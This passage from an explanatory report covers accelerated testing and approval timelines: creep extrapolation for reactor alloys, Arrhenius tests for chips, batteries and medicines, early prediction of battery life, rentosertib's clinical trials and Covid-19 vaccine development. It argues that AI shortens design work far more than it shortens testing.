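Here T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273), t is the time to breaking in hours, log is the logarithm to base 10, and C is a constant for the material, often taken as 20.

Suppose a part has to last 100,000 hours, or 11.4 years, at 700 °C (973 K). With C = 20, the Larson-Miller parameter, T(C + log t), is 973 × (20 + 5) = 24,325. A test at 750 °C (1,023 K) reaches the same value when log t is 3.78, which is about 6,000 hours. At 800 °C it takes about 470 hours.

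| Test temperature | Time to breaking if C = 20 | Time to breaking if C = 17.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 700 °C | 100,000 hours (11.4 years) | 100,000 hours (11.4 years) |
| 750 °C | 6,000 hours (8 months) | 8,000 hours (11 months) |
| 800 °C | 470 hours (20 days) | 820 hours (34 days) |

Wright and Lillo found the second constant, 17.39, for Alloy 617. If a rod of the alloy broke after 470 hours at 800 °C, an engineer who assumed a constant of 20 would predict a life of 100,000 hours at 700 °C. Using 17.39 instead gives about 54,000 hours.

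### How far the code allows engineers to extrapolate

ASME requires far longer tests than the relation alone would suggest. If the relation were perfectly reliable, 20 days in a hotter furnace could replace 11 years of waiting. Idaho National Laboratory says the code allows data to be extrapolated to three times the length of the test, so a rating of 100,000 hours needs about 33,000 hours of data, or 3.75 years. *Alloy 709 Code Qualification Status* (Sham, 2021) gives a factor of five under the guidance for high-temperature reactors at that time, which would shorten the test to 20,000 hours, or 2.3 years.

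Under the general requirements in the 2013 edition of ASME's *Guidelines on the Approval of New Materials*, an applicant must test metal from at least three heats, or separately melted batches. For each heat and temperature, the longest test must exceed 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months, and there must be at least three shorter ones. Eight temperatures would therefore require at least 96 tests. A laboratory with 96 furnaces could run them all at once, but the longest would still take about 14 months.

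The requirement rises to more than 30,000 hours, or equivalent experience in service, when the metal's internal structure may not be stable. Many strong alloys get their strength from fine particles that block the movement of defects through the crystals. Over years at high temperature, the particles can grow coarser or change into a different substance, which weakens the metal. This happened with some high-chromium steels for coal power stations, and authorities had to lower the permitted stresses. A short test may end before the weakening starts, and a much hotter one may dissolve the particles instead of coarsening them.

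### Where the 12 years went

The Alloy 617 project took about five years longer than the 3.75 years of testing and the three years of voting by ASME's committees combined. Some of that time probably went on obtaining metal, testing welds and the effects of repeated loading, and analysing the results. Some creep tests also ran longer than the minimum.

The time spent on the vote was review time. The proposal had to pass a working group, a subgroup and then the full committee, whose volunteer members all meet four times a year. If each body had approved it at the first opportunity, the vote could have taken less than a year. But members had questions about the data, everyone had to agree, and ASME had not added a new high-temperature material of this kind since the 1990s. Richard Wright, who managed the project, told the laboratory that getting the process going again was a big challenge. AI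 could answer a member's technical question in minutes, but the next meeting might still be three months away.

Researchers had studied the alloy since the 1970s and submitted an earlier draft to ASME in 1992, but withdrew it before approval. The laboratory says the research, including this earlier work, took decades and cost tens of millions of dollars.

### Chips in an oven

Chipmakers also use heat to shorten their tests. In a common version of the 1,000-hour stress test, they run 231 chips from three production lots at 125 °C and allow no failures. If 1% of all the chips would fail the test, a sample of 231 would pass only about 10% of the time.

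To work out what the test means for normal use, engineers apply a formula based on the work of the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, who studied how heat speeds up chemical reactions:

acceleration factor = e^[(E ÷ k) × (1 ÷ T_use − 1 ÷ T_test)]

Both temperatures are in kelvins, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.0000862 electronvolts per kelvin. E is the activation energy, roughly the energy that atoms need for the damaging change to happen. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, normal use at 55 °C and a test at 125 °C, the factor is about 78, so the 1,000 hours of testing represent nearly nine years of normal use.

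| Activation energy, electronvolts | Acceleration factor | Normal use covered by 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.5 | 9 months |
| 0.5 | 22 | 2.6 years |
| 0.7 | 78 | 8.9 years |
| 0.9 | 269 | 31 years |

An error of 0.2 electronvolts in the activation energy changes the answer by a factor of about 3.5. Engineers can measure the activation energy by running chips at several temperatures until some fail, but that takes longer than the standard test. A chip can also fail in several ways, each with its own activation energy. If a test covers nine years of one kind of damage but only nine months of another, every chip could pass and many still fail in their second year.

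A hotter oven would shorten the test further. For damage with an activation energy of 0.7 eV, 300 hours at 150 °C or about 100 hours at 175 °C would be equivalent to 1,000 hours at 125 °C. But at those temperatures the plastic around the chip may soften, and chips could fail from damage that would never occur at 55 °C. Slow damage with a low activation energy would also speed up much less, so the shorter test would cover less of it. Chipmakers therefore run separate tests for humidity, repeated heating and cooling, and other stresses.

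### A hot test that was wrong by two years

Few researchers run a test long enough to find out whether the accelerated results were accurate. Lam, Cui and colleagues (2025) did so in *A decade of insights*, storing 232 lithium-ion battery cells of eight types from five manufacturers at several temperatures for up to 13 years. Batteries lose capacity even when unused, which matters for electric cars because they are parked about 90% of the time.

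The Arrhenius formula, applied to test results at 45 °C and 60 °C, predicted that one type of Panasonic cell, stored half charged, would take 128 weeks to lose 10% of its capacity at 24 °C. The cells actually took 231 weeks, nearly two years longer. A company that relied on the hot tests could have rejected a battery that was good enough.

Predictions for most of the other storage conditions that Lam and colleagues compared were also far off, though one type of cell followed the formula fairly closely. Two similar Panasonic cells responded differently to temperature, so engineers can't safely assume that similar cells have the same activation energy. The most likely explanation is that several reactions age a battery at once, and the contribution of each changes with temperature and time. Charging a lithium-ion cell at low temperature may also cause metallic lithium to build up on one electrode,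 which a test in a hot oven would not reveal.

Overestimating a part's life is more dangerous than underestimating it. Wright and Lillo mention stainless-steel tubes under internal pressure that leaked sooner than creep tests had predicted. The tests had pulled rods in one direction, while pressure strains a tube in several. ASME responded by adding another stress limit, meant to keep metal out of the final stage of creep, when holes inside it were thought to spread. ASME specialists later advised against using that limit for Alloy 617, because the alloy spends much of its life in that stage without many holes forming.

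### Medicines on the shelf

Drug companies have to show that a medicine will still work at the end of its shelf life. For an ordinary drug stored at room temperature, international guidelines have long asked for at least 12 months of data from three batches at the normal temperature and six months at 40 °C. If the activation energy is 0.86 electronvolts, a fairly typical value, the drug ages five times faster at 40 °C than at 25 °C, so six months at the higher temperature are equivalent to two and a half years at the lower one. Regulators still want the 12 months of real-time data. If the results are good, they may accept a shelf life up to twice as long as the real-time test, but no more than a year longer.

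The rules are stricter for vaccines and other medicines made of proteins. Regulators base their shelf life mainly on real-time data, because heat can make a protein unfold, which may never happen in a refrigerator.

Shelf-life tests often add nothing to a drug's lead time because they can run during clinical trials. They can cause a delay when a company changes the recipe or packaging late, since it may have to make new batches and test them for another year. Companies can start with a short shelf life and extend it as the same batches get older.

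### Predicting a battery's life from its first weeks

Another way to shorten an ageing test is to run it at normal speed, stop early and predict the rest. Data from a battery's first 50 cycles can then be used like a surrogate endpoint in a clinical trial, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. Since at least 2019, researchers have predicted battery lifetimes from the first 100 cycles, mostly for cells similar to those in the training data. More recently, they have tried to predict lifetimes for designs that were not in the training data.

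Zhang and colleagues used three programs to cut the testing of 123 large cells from 1,333 days to 33. The first chooses which cells to build and run for 50 cycles. The second fits a physical model of a battery to the measurements and estimates 14 quantities, such as how easily lithium moves through each electrode. The third, trained on older batteries, uses those quantities and their changes over the 50 cycles to predict when each cell will wear out. The first program then learns from these predictions and estimates the lives of the remaining cells, so nobody has to build them.

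The 123 cells formed 37 groups, and the cells within each group had the same design and test conditions. When the researchers used early measurements from every cell, their predictions of a group's average life were off by 6.4% on average. When they used only about half the cells, the average error rose to 7.2%. For the 11 groups without any measurements, it was 7.4%, but some of the errors were large. The root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors, was 142 cycles for these groups and 56 for the others.

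University of Michigan Engineering's *AI tool predicts battery cycle life with just a few days’ data* (2026) reports that a full test of a single battery design takes a few months to years, while a 50-cycle test takes a few days to weeks. The battery maker Farasis Energy funded the work and supplied the cells, so testing the tool on another company's cells would be a useful check.

Researchers can also save time by choosing their tests better. Vu (2025), in *Machine Learning Breakthrough Transforms Battery Lifespan Prediction*, describes a method from Berkeley Lab that first tests the conditions where a model's predictions are least certain. This reduces the number of experiments, though each one still takes as long.

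### New chemistries

Zhang and colleagues' cells were all lithium-ion, though some used new electrode materials such as silicon and very high-nickel mixtures. *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025), published in a journal in September 2026, reports a harder test. Its general model uses 13 lithium-ion datasets covering 820 cells and predicts lifetime from the voltage and current in up to 100 early cycles. For lithium-ion cells not in its training data, the average error was about 15%.

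The general model did badly on sodium-ion batteries, zinc-ion batteries and a set of large industrial lithium-ion cells. The researchers then trained it further on some cells of each kind that had already gone through a full-life test. After that, its error was lower than the best competing model's by 19% for sodium-ion, 31% for zinc-ion and 42% for the large lithium-ion cells.

A company developing its first sodium-ion cell therefore still has to run the long test. By its tenth design, it may have enough data to judge most candidates within weeks. Sharing data would let more companies do this, and the model did improve as the researchers gave it more data. But data are still scarce, and 418 of the 532 combinations of battery and test conditions in the paper's full collection have only one cell.

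Another difficulty is that some batteries lose capacity slowly for hundreds of cycles and then fail quickly. Engineers call this change a knee because of the bend it makes in a graph of capacity. The review *“Knees” in lithium-ion battery aging trajectories* (2022) describes knees as challenging to predict. *Chemistry-aware battery degradation prediction under simulated real-world cyclic protocols* (2025) reports accurate predictions of lifetime and knees for cells under randomly varying loads, which are closer to real driving than the fixed cycles of most laboratory tests.

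A few weeks of cycling also show little about ageing in storage. Lam and colleagues fitted simple curves to the early part of their room-temperature data to see how soon they could predict when a cell would lose 10% of its capacity. They needed almost five years of data to predict this to within six months for 90% of the cells. For one cell, the forecast was at first more than two years too short and later four years too long. A better model could probably do this with less data, but its developers would need to check it against old cells, which are scarce.

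### Approving a material in stages

A plant can open before its materials are rated for their whole working life. The US programme for Alloy 709, a stainless steel for advanced reactors, plans to get a rating of 100,000 hours first, then 300,000 and finally 500,000. Laboratories start the creep tests for all three ratings at the same time. The table shows how long the longest test would take under each of the two extrapolation factors.

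| Rated life | Continuous use | Longest test, factor of five | Longest test, factor of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 hours | 11.4 years | 2.3 years | 3.8 years |
| 300,000 hours | 34 years | 6.8 years | 11.4 years |
| 500,000 hours | 57 years | 11.4 years | 19 years |

*Code Qualification of Alloy 709* reports that the programme finished generating data for the first rating in 2024.

Staging can take the longest tests off the critical path. Suppose the first tests take 2.3 years, ASME's vote takes three and building the reactor takes another five, so the reactor opens after a little over ten years. With an extrapolation factor of five, the tests for a 500,000-hour rating finish about a year later, when the part has used only a tenth of its first rating. ASME then has about ten years to approve an extension.

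The owner risks having to replace the part early or run the reactor at a lower temperature if the longer tests turn out badly. Designers can reduce the possible loss by making the part easy to reach and replace, which is more practical for a heat exchanger than for the main vessel.

Alloy 617 is at the first stage. ASME approved it through a code case, a separate document that lets designers use a material before it is included in the main code. The data stop at 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, while those for the established stainless steels go up to 300,000 hours. *High Temperature Codes and Standards* describes the alloy as a candidate for the vessel of a small experimental reactor that TerraPower is designing. An experiment may not need more than 11 years, but a commercial plant meant to run for 60 years would need a longer rating or several replacement vessels.

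Owners can also test metal that ages inside the plant. Ordinary nuclear power stations have long kept samples of their vessel steel near the core, where radiation is more intense than at the vessel wall. The samples age faster than the wall, so engineers can test them to see what the wall will be like some years later. In the new reactors, heat, load, corrosion and radiation act together, so samples would have to be exposed to all four. Idaho National Laboratory is developing a framework that would let regulators license new materials on condition that owners monitor them in service.

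Even with ASME approval, the nuclear regulator decides whether to grant a licence. In a letter, *Information on Nonmandatory Appendix HBB-Y* (2025), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) called ASME's guidance on data for new materials useful but said it could not endorse the guidance because it concerns applications to another organisation. The NRC suggested that designers show their data to ASME's committees, whose members include NRC staff, to identify problems early.

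Better simulation could shorten creep tests. Sham notes that larger extrapolation factors might be acceptable if researchers used simulations, checked against experiments, to work out what causes a metal to creep. A factor of ten would cut the test for a 500,000-hour rating from 11.4 years to 5.7. AI could help build such simulations, and researchers could check them immediately against creep tests that began decades ago. A new alloy would still need tests long enough to show whether its structure was changing as the simulation predicted.

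## Taking a drug through clinical trials: rentosertib and the usual timetable

Doctors can't speed up a disease to see whether a drug works, the way engineers can heat a metal to make it fail sooner. They have to find patients, treat them and wait. Rentosertib, a pill for a lung disease, is a useful example because AI shortened the work before the trials, and its developer has given dates for nearly every step.

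Rentosertib is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Median survival after diagnosis is about two to four years. American regulators approved two drugs for it in 2014, but these only slow the decline. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that rentosertib targets and to design the molecule.

### From target to candidate in 18 months

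Insilico's software ranked possible targets using data from patients' lung tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and the scientific literature. TNIK, a protein that helps drive scarring, ranked highest. A second program generated molecules to fit into a pocket in TNIK, and chemists made and tested the most promising ones. The early molecules bound to TNIK well, but liver enzymes broke them down too fast and they hardly dissolved, so the chemists had to improve them. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that it took roughly 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a candidate drug.

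Insilico Medicine (2026) gives 2.5 to 4 years as the usual time for this stage, and a review, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, gives 3 to 5. By these estimates, AI saved 1 to 3.5 years. The comparison is rough because nobody ran the same project without AI. Insilico also sells its target-finding software, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

### A 12-week trial with 71 patients

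Companies usually test a drug in three phases. Phase 1 checks safety in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 looks for a suitable dose and early signs that the drug works in patients, and Phase 3 tests whether it does. Insilico first gave rentosertib to people in 2021, and 78 healthy volunteers took part in its main Phase 1 trial.

The Phase 2a trial gave 71 Chinese patients one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Doctors measured forced vital capacity (FVC), the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. According to Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*, FVC rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose, 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the 17 patients on placebo. *Nature Medicine* published the results on 3 June 2025.

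The difference of about 119 millilitres is encouraging but uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for the two groups imply an interval for the difference of very roughly −10 to 250 millilitres, which includes zero. FVC is also hard to measure consistently. In two patients, readings from two visits before treatment began differed by more than 600 millilitres.

Promising IPF drugs have failed at the next stage before. FibroGen's pamrevlumab slowed the loss of lung capacity in a 48-week Phase 2 trial with 103 patients, but in 2023 it failed in a Phase 3 trial more than three times as large.

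### Eleven years, if all goes well

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September 2026 that the first patient in its Phase 3 trial had taken rentosertib. The company aims for approval within four years, by September 2030. The planned dates below come from Proffitt's *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026), and most of the earlier dates come from Insilico Medicine's *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*.

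| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Software identifies TNIK |
| February 2021 | Insilico chooses the candidate |
| 2021 | First tests in people |
| Spring 2023 | Phase 2a starts |
| August 2024 | Last Phase 2a patient finishes |
| September 2026 | Phase 3 starts |
| November 2028 | Last Phase 3 patient joins (planned) |
| December 2029 | First Phase 3 results (planned) |
| March 2030 | Application for approval (planned) |
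| September 2030 | Approval (planned) |

On this plan, rentosertib will take about 11 years to get from target to approval, and nearly nine of those years come after the first tests in people. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that once a company has a candidate, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Without AI, slower discovery might have stretched the total to between 12 and 14½ years. If AI had found the drug in a day, the total would still be about nine and a half years.

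Treatment takes up only a small part of those nine years. It lasted 12 weeks per patient in Phase 2a and will last 52 weeks per patient in Phase 3, a total of less than 15 months.

The 25 months between the last Phase 2a visit and the first Phase 3 dose are longer than the whole search for the molecule. In that time, Insilico had to analyse the results, agree a plan with regulators and raise money. The gap could have been longer, but the company skipped Phase 2b, a larger trial that companies often use to settle the dose, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*.

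Skipping Phase 2b is risky because the choice of dose rests largely on 18 patients. A competing drug, admilparant, shows how hard the choice can be. Bristol Myers Squibb tested two doses in a Phase 3 trial with about 1,255 IPF patients. The lower dose significantly improved FVC after 52 weeks compared with placebo, but the higher one did not (Johnson, 2026, *ALOFT-IPF*).

### The usual timetable

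Rentosertib's trials are taking about as long as those of other drugs. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) covers 405 innovative drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2010 and 2020. The median time from the first trial in people to approval was 8.3 years and stayed stable, though some drugs took more than 20 years. These figures leave out the years companies spent on drugs that failed.

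*Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* quotes a higher average of 10.5 years for 2011 to 2020: 2.3 for Phase 1, 3.6 for Phase 2, 3.3 for Phase 3 and 1.3 for the regulatory process. Recent figures show no sign that AI is speeding up the process. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), the average rose from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 in 2025. Those figures come from IQVIA, which runs trials for drug makers.

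### Where the time goes

The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development has measured how long each stage of a Phase 2 or Phase 3 trial takes. Its averages, shown below in days, are taken from *The State of Clinical Trials* (2025), conference slides by CTTI, a partnership founded by the FDA and Duke University.

| Stage | Outside cancer | Cancer | Rare diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: final plan to first patient | 146 | 148 | 173 |
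| First patient's first visit to last patient's last visit | 852 | 1,327 | 1,074 |
| Close-out: last visit to final database | 60 | 69 | 61 |

The middle stage, which combines recruitment and treatment, takes up about 80% of a trial outside cancer. IQVIA puts recruitment alone at 16.3 months in 2025. If that also holds for trials outside cancer, the last patient's treatment and follow-up take about another year. Recruitment takes a larger share of the time in rentosertib's Phase 3 plan, which allows 26 months to recruit 320 patients, 12 to treat the last one and about one to produce the first results.

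AI can clean data and write reports quickly, but removing close-out altogether would save only two months per trial. Shortening start-up could save more. Hospitals and companies spend much of that time negotiating contracts and budgets. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* describes a medical device trial at four American children's hospitals, where the average time from the company's first contact to the first patient was 64 weeks. Contract talks alone averaged 41 weeks. Four hospitals is a small sample, but drug trials need similar agreements. Software can draft a contract in minutes, but lawyers on both sides still have to accept it.

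The table leaves out the gaps between trials. *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (Roland, 2025) puts these at 17 months per drug in 2024, down from a peak of 32 in 2022. They grew by three months in 2025, according to *Global R&D Trends 2026* (IQVIA Institute, 2026).

A company can shorten a gap through at-risk work, which means choosing hospitals, signing contracts and making the drug for Phase 3 before it has the Phase 2 results. If Insilico had cut its 25-month gap to three months, it would have saved nearly two years, about as much as AI saved in discovery. But only 31% of drugs moved from Phase 2 to Phase 3 between 2014 and 2021, according to the Tufts figures, so a company that always prepared early would waste the work about two times out of three.

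### How many deaths a trial needs

Many trials of drugs for heart disease or cancer count events, such as deaths or heart attacks. The number of events determines how precise the result is, so a trial with thousands of patients may still give an imprecise result if few of them have had an event.

Statisticians describe the effect with a hazard ratio, the risk of an event at any moment in the treated group divided by the risk in the control group. A ratio of 0.75 means the drug lowers the risk by a quarter. For two groups of equal size,

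events needed ≈ 4(zα + zβ)² ÷ (ln hazard ratio)²

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The value of zα depends on the accepted risk of a false positive. It is 1.96 at the usual two-sided 5% level, at which a useless drug would appear to have an effect, good or bad, one time in 20. The value of zβ depends on the trial's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, and is 1.28 for 90% power.

The formula follows from the uncertainty in the measured effect. With d events in total, the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is about 2 ÷ √d. For a trial to have a 90% chance of a significant result, the true logarithm must be 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors from zero. Setting its size equal to 3.24 × 2 ÷ √d and solving for d gives the formula.

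Detecting a hazard ratio of 0.75 requires about 508 events, compared with only about 88 for a ratio of 0.5. The months needed to observe that many events depend on how fast patients join and how often events happen. The table assumes that patients join at a steady rate, nobody drops out and the risk stays constant.

| Hazard ratio | Patients joining per month | Planned total | Monthly risk in control group | Time to enough events |
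|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 100 | 2,000 | 1% | 44 months |
| 0.75 | 200 | 2,000 | 1% | 39 months |
| 0.75 | 200 | 4,000 | 1% | 26 months |
| 0.75 | 100 | 2,000 | 2% | 27 months |
| 0.5 | 100 | 2,000 | 1% | 16 months |

Recruiting the same 2,000 patients twice as fast saves only five months, because most of the wait comes after they join. Recruiting twice as fast and also doubling the number of patients saves 18 months. Researchers can also shorten the trial by choosing patients at higher risk, though the result may then apply to fewer people. A drug that halves the risk saves the most time, and its trial would end before all 2,000 patients had joined.

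Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial has only 320 patients, but a trial would need 508 deaths to have a 90% chance of detecting a 25% reduction in deaths. A trial that measures lung capacity needs fewer patients because every patient contributes a measurement. If changes over a year vary between patients with a standard deviation of 300 millilitres, a trial with two groups of 160 would have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of about 109 millilitres between the groups' average changes.

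### Treating people for a year

Regulators also want to know whether a drug is safe in long-term use, since some side effects appear only after months. In 1994, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, set out the usual minimum in its E1 guideline. For medicines taken long-term for conditions that aren't life-threatening, the guideline recommends giving the drug to about 1,500 people in total, with 300 to 600 treated for six months and at least 100 for a year.

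Following 100 patients for a year provides only a rough check on safety. If a drug harmed 3% of patients in a certain way within a year, the chance of seeing no cases among 100 would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. A year without cases therefore makes a rate above 3% unlikely, but a harm that affects one patient in 1,000 could easily go unnoticed.

This year doesn't have to lengthen a programme, because patients from earlier trials can keep taking the drug while the company runs the next trial. It limits how quickly a programme can finish when a drug works so well that its main trial is short. Regulators can be more flexible about fatal diseases such as IPF.

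### More hospitals and simpler trials

Insilico expects to need about 50 hospitals to recruit 320 patients in 26 months, which is one patient per hospital every four months. With 100 hospitals recruiting at the same rate, enrollment would take 13 months and results would come after 26 months instead of 39. With 200 hospitals, results would come after just under 20 months. Even if every patient joined on the first day, the company would wait about 13 months for results.

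The disease is rare. Ren and colleagues quote an American estimate of 6.8 new cases per 100,000 people a year. But if the rate in China is similar, the country has about 95,000 new cases a year, roughly 300 times as many as the trial needs. The main constraint is finding eligible patients near a participating hospital who are willing to take part. AI could help by searching medical records for eligible patients.

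Adding hospitals gives diminishing returns. According to CTTI, the average Phase 3 trial grew from 65 sites in 2015 to 106 in 2025, a 63% increase, while the number of patients rose by only 23%. Each site recruited about seven patients, down from nine. Trials also became more demanding, with the number of procedures rising from 187 to 301. Dropping unnecessary tests would make it easier for hospitals and patients to take part.

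Better planning could also prevent changes partway through a trial. Between 2018 and 2021, 82% of Phase 3 trials had at least one substantial amendment to their plan. If AI caught a mistake before the trial began, it would avoid another round of approvals and retraining, just as catching a chip design error early avoids a respin.

Sources disagree about how badly trial recruitment goes wrong. A Walgreens executive told the CTTI conference that 80% of trials miss their recruitment deadlines, but the pharmacy chain was selling recruitment services. *Benchmarking Site Activation and Patient Enrollment* (2024), a Tufts study, found that most trials enrolled more patients than planned and that timelines were shorter than expected.

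### Looking at the results early

In an adaptive trial, researchers may drop a dose that isn't working, add patients or stop early, according to rules they set in advance. Each extra look at the data is another chance for a fluke, so early results have to meet a stricter standard.

The 44-month trial in the first row of the table could include one interim analysis after half the events, 254, have occurred, which takes about 26 months. Under the commonly used O'Brien-Fleming rule, the trial can stop early for success only if the result is at least 2.80 standard errors from zero, instead of the usual 1.96. A drug with a true hazard ratio of 0.75 would meet that threshold about 31% of the time, ending the trial 18 months early. Otherwise the trial would run to its normal end. Researchers can also use the interim analysis to stop testing a drug that has little chance of succeeding.

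Some adaptive trials combine Phases 2 and 3. Researchers start with several doses, choose the best one and continue with it at the same hospitals. This can remove the gap between phases, but researchers have to plan the large trial before they know much about the drug. Adaptive and other new designs made up only 19% of trials in 2024, according to Roland.

### RECOVERY: an answer in 89 days

A platform trial tests several drugs against one shared control group, and researchers can add new drugs as it runs. Testing five drugs in separate trials takes ten groups of patients, while a platform trial takes six. It also needs only one set of contracts and one network of hospitals.

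The best-known example is RECOVERY, the University of Oxford's UK trial of treatments for people in hospital with Covid-19. The team drafted the plan on 10 March 2020, and the first patient joined on 19 March. On 16 June, 89 days after that, the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. In the published results, 22.9% of the 2,104 patients on dexamethasone died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 who received usual care alone. British hospitals began using the drug for Covid-19 on the day of the announcement.

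The RECOVERY trial took nine days to start, while the average trial outside cancer takes 146. Ethics committees and regulators gave it priority, and doctors at around 175 hospitals could enrol patients with a short online form. The researchers took much of the follow-up data from existing health records. Other trials could adopt most of these measures.

The disease also made RECOVERY fast. Thousands of patients arrived within weeks, about a quarter of them died, and 28 days was long enough to see the effect. The two groups had 1,592 deaths between them, three times the number the formula requires to detect a hazard ratio of 0.75. Doctors had used dexamethasone for decades, so it didn't need a Phase 1 trial, whereas the Covid-19 vaccines were new and had to go through all three phases. An IPF trial run in the same way as RECOVERY might save four or five months of start-up and much of the recruitment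 time, but it would still have to follow patients for a year.

### New rules in 2025 and 2026

Governments are trying to shorten the time it takes to set up a trial. In 2025 the UK aimed to cut the set-up time for commercial trials from about 250 days to 150 by March 2026. New trial regulations took effect there in April 2026. Saving 100 days on each of three trials in a row would shorten a programme by about ten months. In September 2025 China, where Insilico is running its Phase 3 trial, introduced a review of 30 working days, half the usual limit, for some trial applications.

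US FDA leaders said in February 2026 that the agency would normally accept one main trial with supporting evidence, instead of two. This saves a lot of money but less time, because companies often run the two trials at the same time. It helps most with rare diseases, where both trials would compete for the same patients. In 2025, the ICH published a draft guideline on adaptive trials, which should make it easier for companies to use one design in several countries.

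Few drugs that have reached the market could have benefited much from these changes, so it's too early to see an effect on average development times.

### Measuring something sooner

Researchers can get an answer earlier by measuring a surrogate endpoint in place of the outcomes patients care about. In IPF, they can measure lung capacity instead of how comfortably patients breathe or how long they live. In cancer, they often measure whether tumours shrink, or how long it takes before they grow, instead of waiting for deaths.

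The FDA's accelerated approval programme lets companies sell drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate endpoint, usually on condition that they confirm the benefit later. Brown and colleagues found that drugs in the programme spent three years less in clinical development (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.5 years). They adjusted for several other regulatory factors, but some of the difference may still come from the kinds of drugs that qualify. In a 2019 study of cancer drugs in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Emerson Chen and colleagues estimated that using surrogates saved only about 11 months.

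Some surrogates have been badly wrong. In the 1980s doctors gave drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because patients with these heartbeats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

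A mistaken approval can also take years to reverse. In 2011 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, because women who took it were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. A larger trial, published in 2019, found that the drug neither reduced premature births nor improved babies' health. The FDA withdrew its approval in 2023, when Makena had been on the market for 12 years.

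AI may find better surrogates by combining many measurements. In the rentosertib trial, the levels of certain blood proteins changed along with patients' lung capacity. But to show that an early change in those proteins predicts survival, researchers need trials that followed patients long enough to record deaths, ideally trials of several different drugs. They can use old trials if someone kept the blood samples. A surrogate for a new type of drug is harder to check, because the drug may change the measurement without changing the disease.

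### Better drugs

AI could also help by choosing candidates that are more likely to work. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that 75% of AI-enabled drugs from small companies succeeded in Phase 1, well above the rate for similar companies' other drugs. In Phase 2, where most drugs fail, the AI-enabled ones did no better than the rest. The sample was small, and too few of the drugs had finished Phase 3 to compare.

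Phase 2 matters most because it is where most drugs fail. In the Tufts figures, 63% of drugs pass Phase 1, 31% pass Phase 2 and 58% pass Phase 3, so a company needs about nine candidates for each one it submits for approval. Raising the Phase 1 rate to 75% would reduce that to about seven and a half, while doubling the Phase 2 rate would reduce it to between four and five. Fewer failures wouldn't shorten any single trial, but patients would get a treatment years sooner if the first drug worked instead of the third.

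Drugs with larger effects make trials shorter, as the event formula shows. Elexacaftor, part of a combination treatment for cystic fibrosis, helps correct the faulty protein that causes the disease. It went from the start of clinical testing to approval in 1,043 days, less than three years, without accelerated approval. In the main trial of about 400 patients, lung function was roughly 14 percentage points better than with placebo after only four weeks.

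Vertex, which developed elexacaftor, had also developed three earlier cystic fibrosis drugs, each of which spent more than 2,000 days in clinical development. Brown and colleagues credit elexacaftor's faster approval partly to what the company and regulators had learned from those drugs. Researchers had known the faulty gene behind cystic fibrosis since 1989. For most common diseases, they have no single cause to correct, so AI would have to find better targets before trials could become as short as elexacaftor's.

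## Compressing a vaccine programme: Covid-19 in 2020

Elexacaftor spent three years in clinical development, which is very short for a new drug, but the first Covid-19 vaccines took less than one. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech received US authorisation 335 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and the American company Moderna received it after 342 days.

Both vaccines contain tiny droplets of fat that hold messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. After an injection, a person's cells make the spike protein on the surface of the virus, and the immune system learns to attack it.

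### Two days of design

Most of the dates below come from CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) and from a briefing document the FDA (2020) wrote for its advisers. CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, is a foundation that funds vaccine development.

| Stage | Pfizer–BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese scientists publish the sequence | 11 January | 11 January |
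| First volunteer receives a dose | 23 April | 16 March |
| Phase 3 starts | 27 July | 27 July |
| Company announces first Phase 3 results | 9 November | 16 November |
| Company applies to the FDA | 20 November | 30 November |
| FDA authorises emergency use | 11 December | 18 December |

Moderna settled its vaccine design by 13 January, two days after the virus's genetic sequence came out. The NESS, a science blog, points out that the company spent most of the next 11 months on clinical trials. If AI had designed the vaccine in a second, Moderna would have needed 340 days instead of 342. Moderna's first doses were ready 42 days after the sequence came out.

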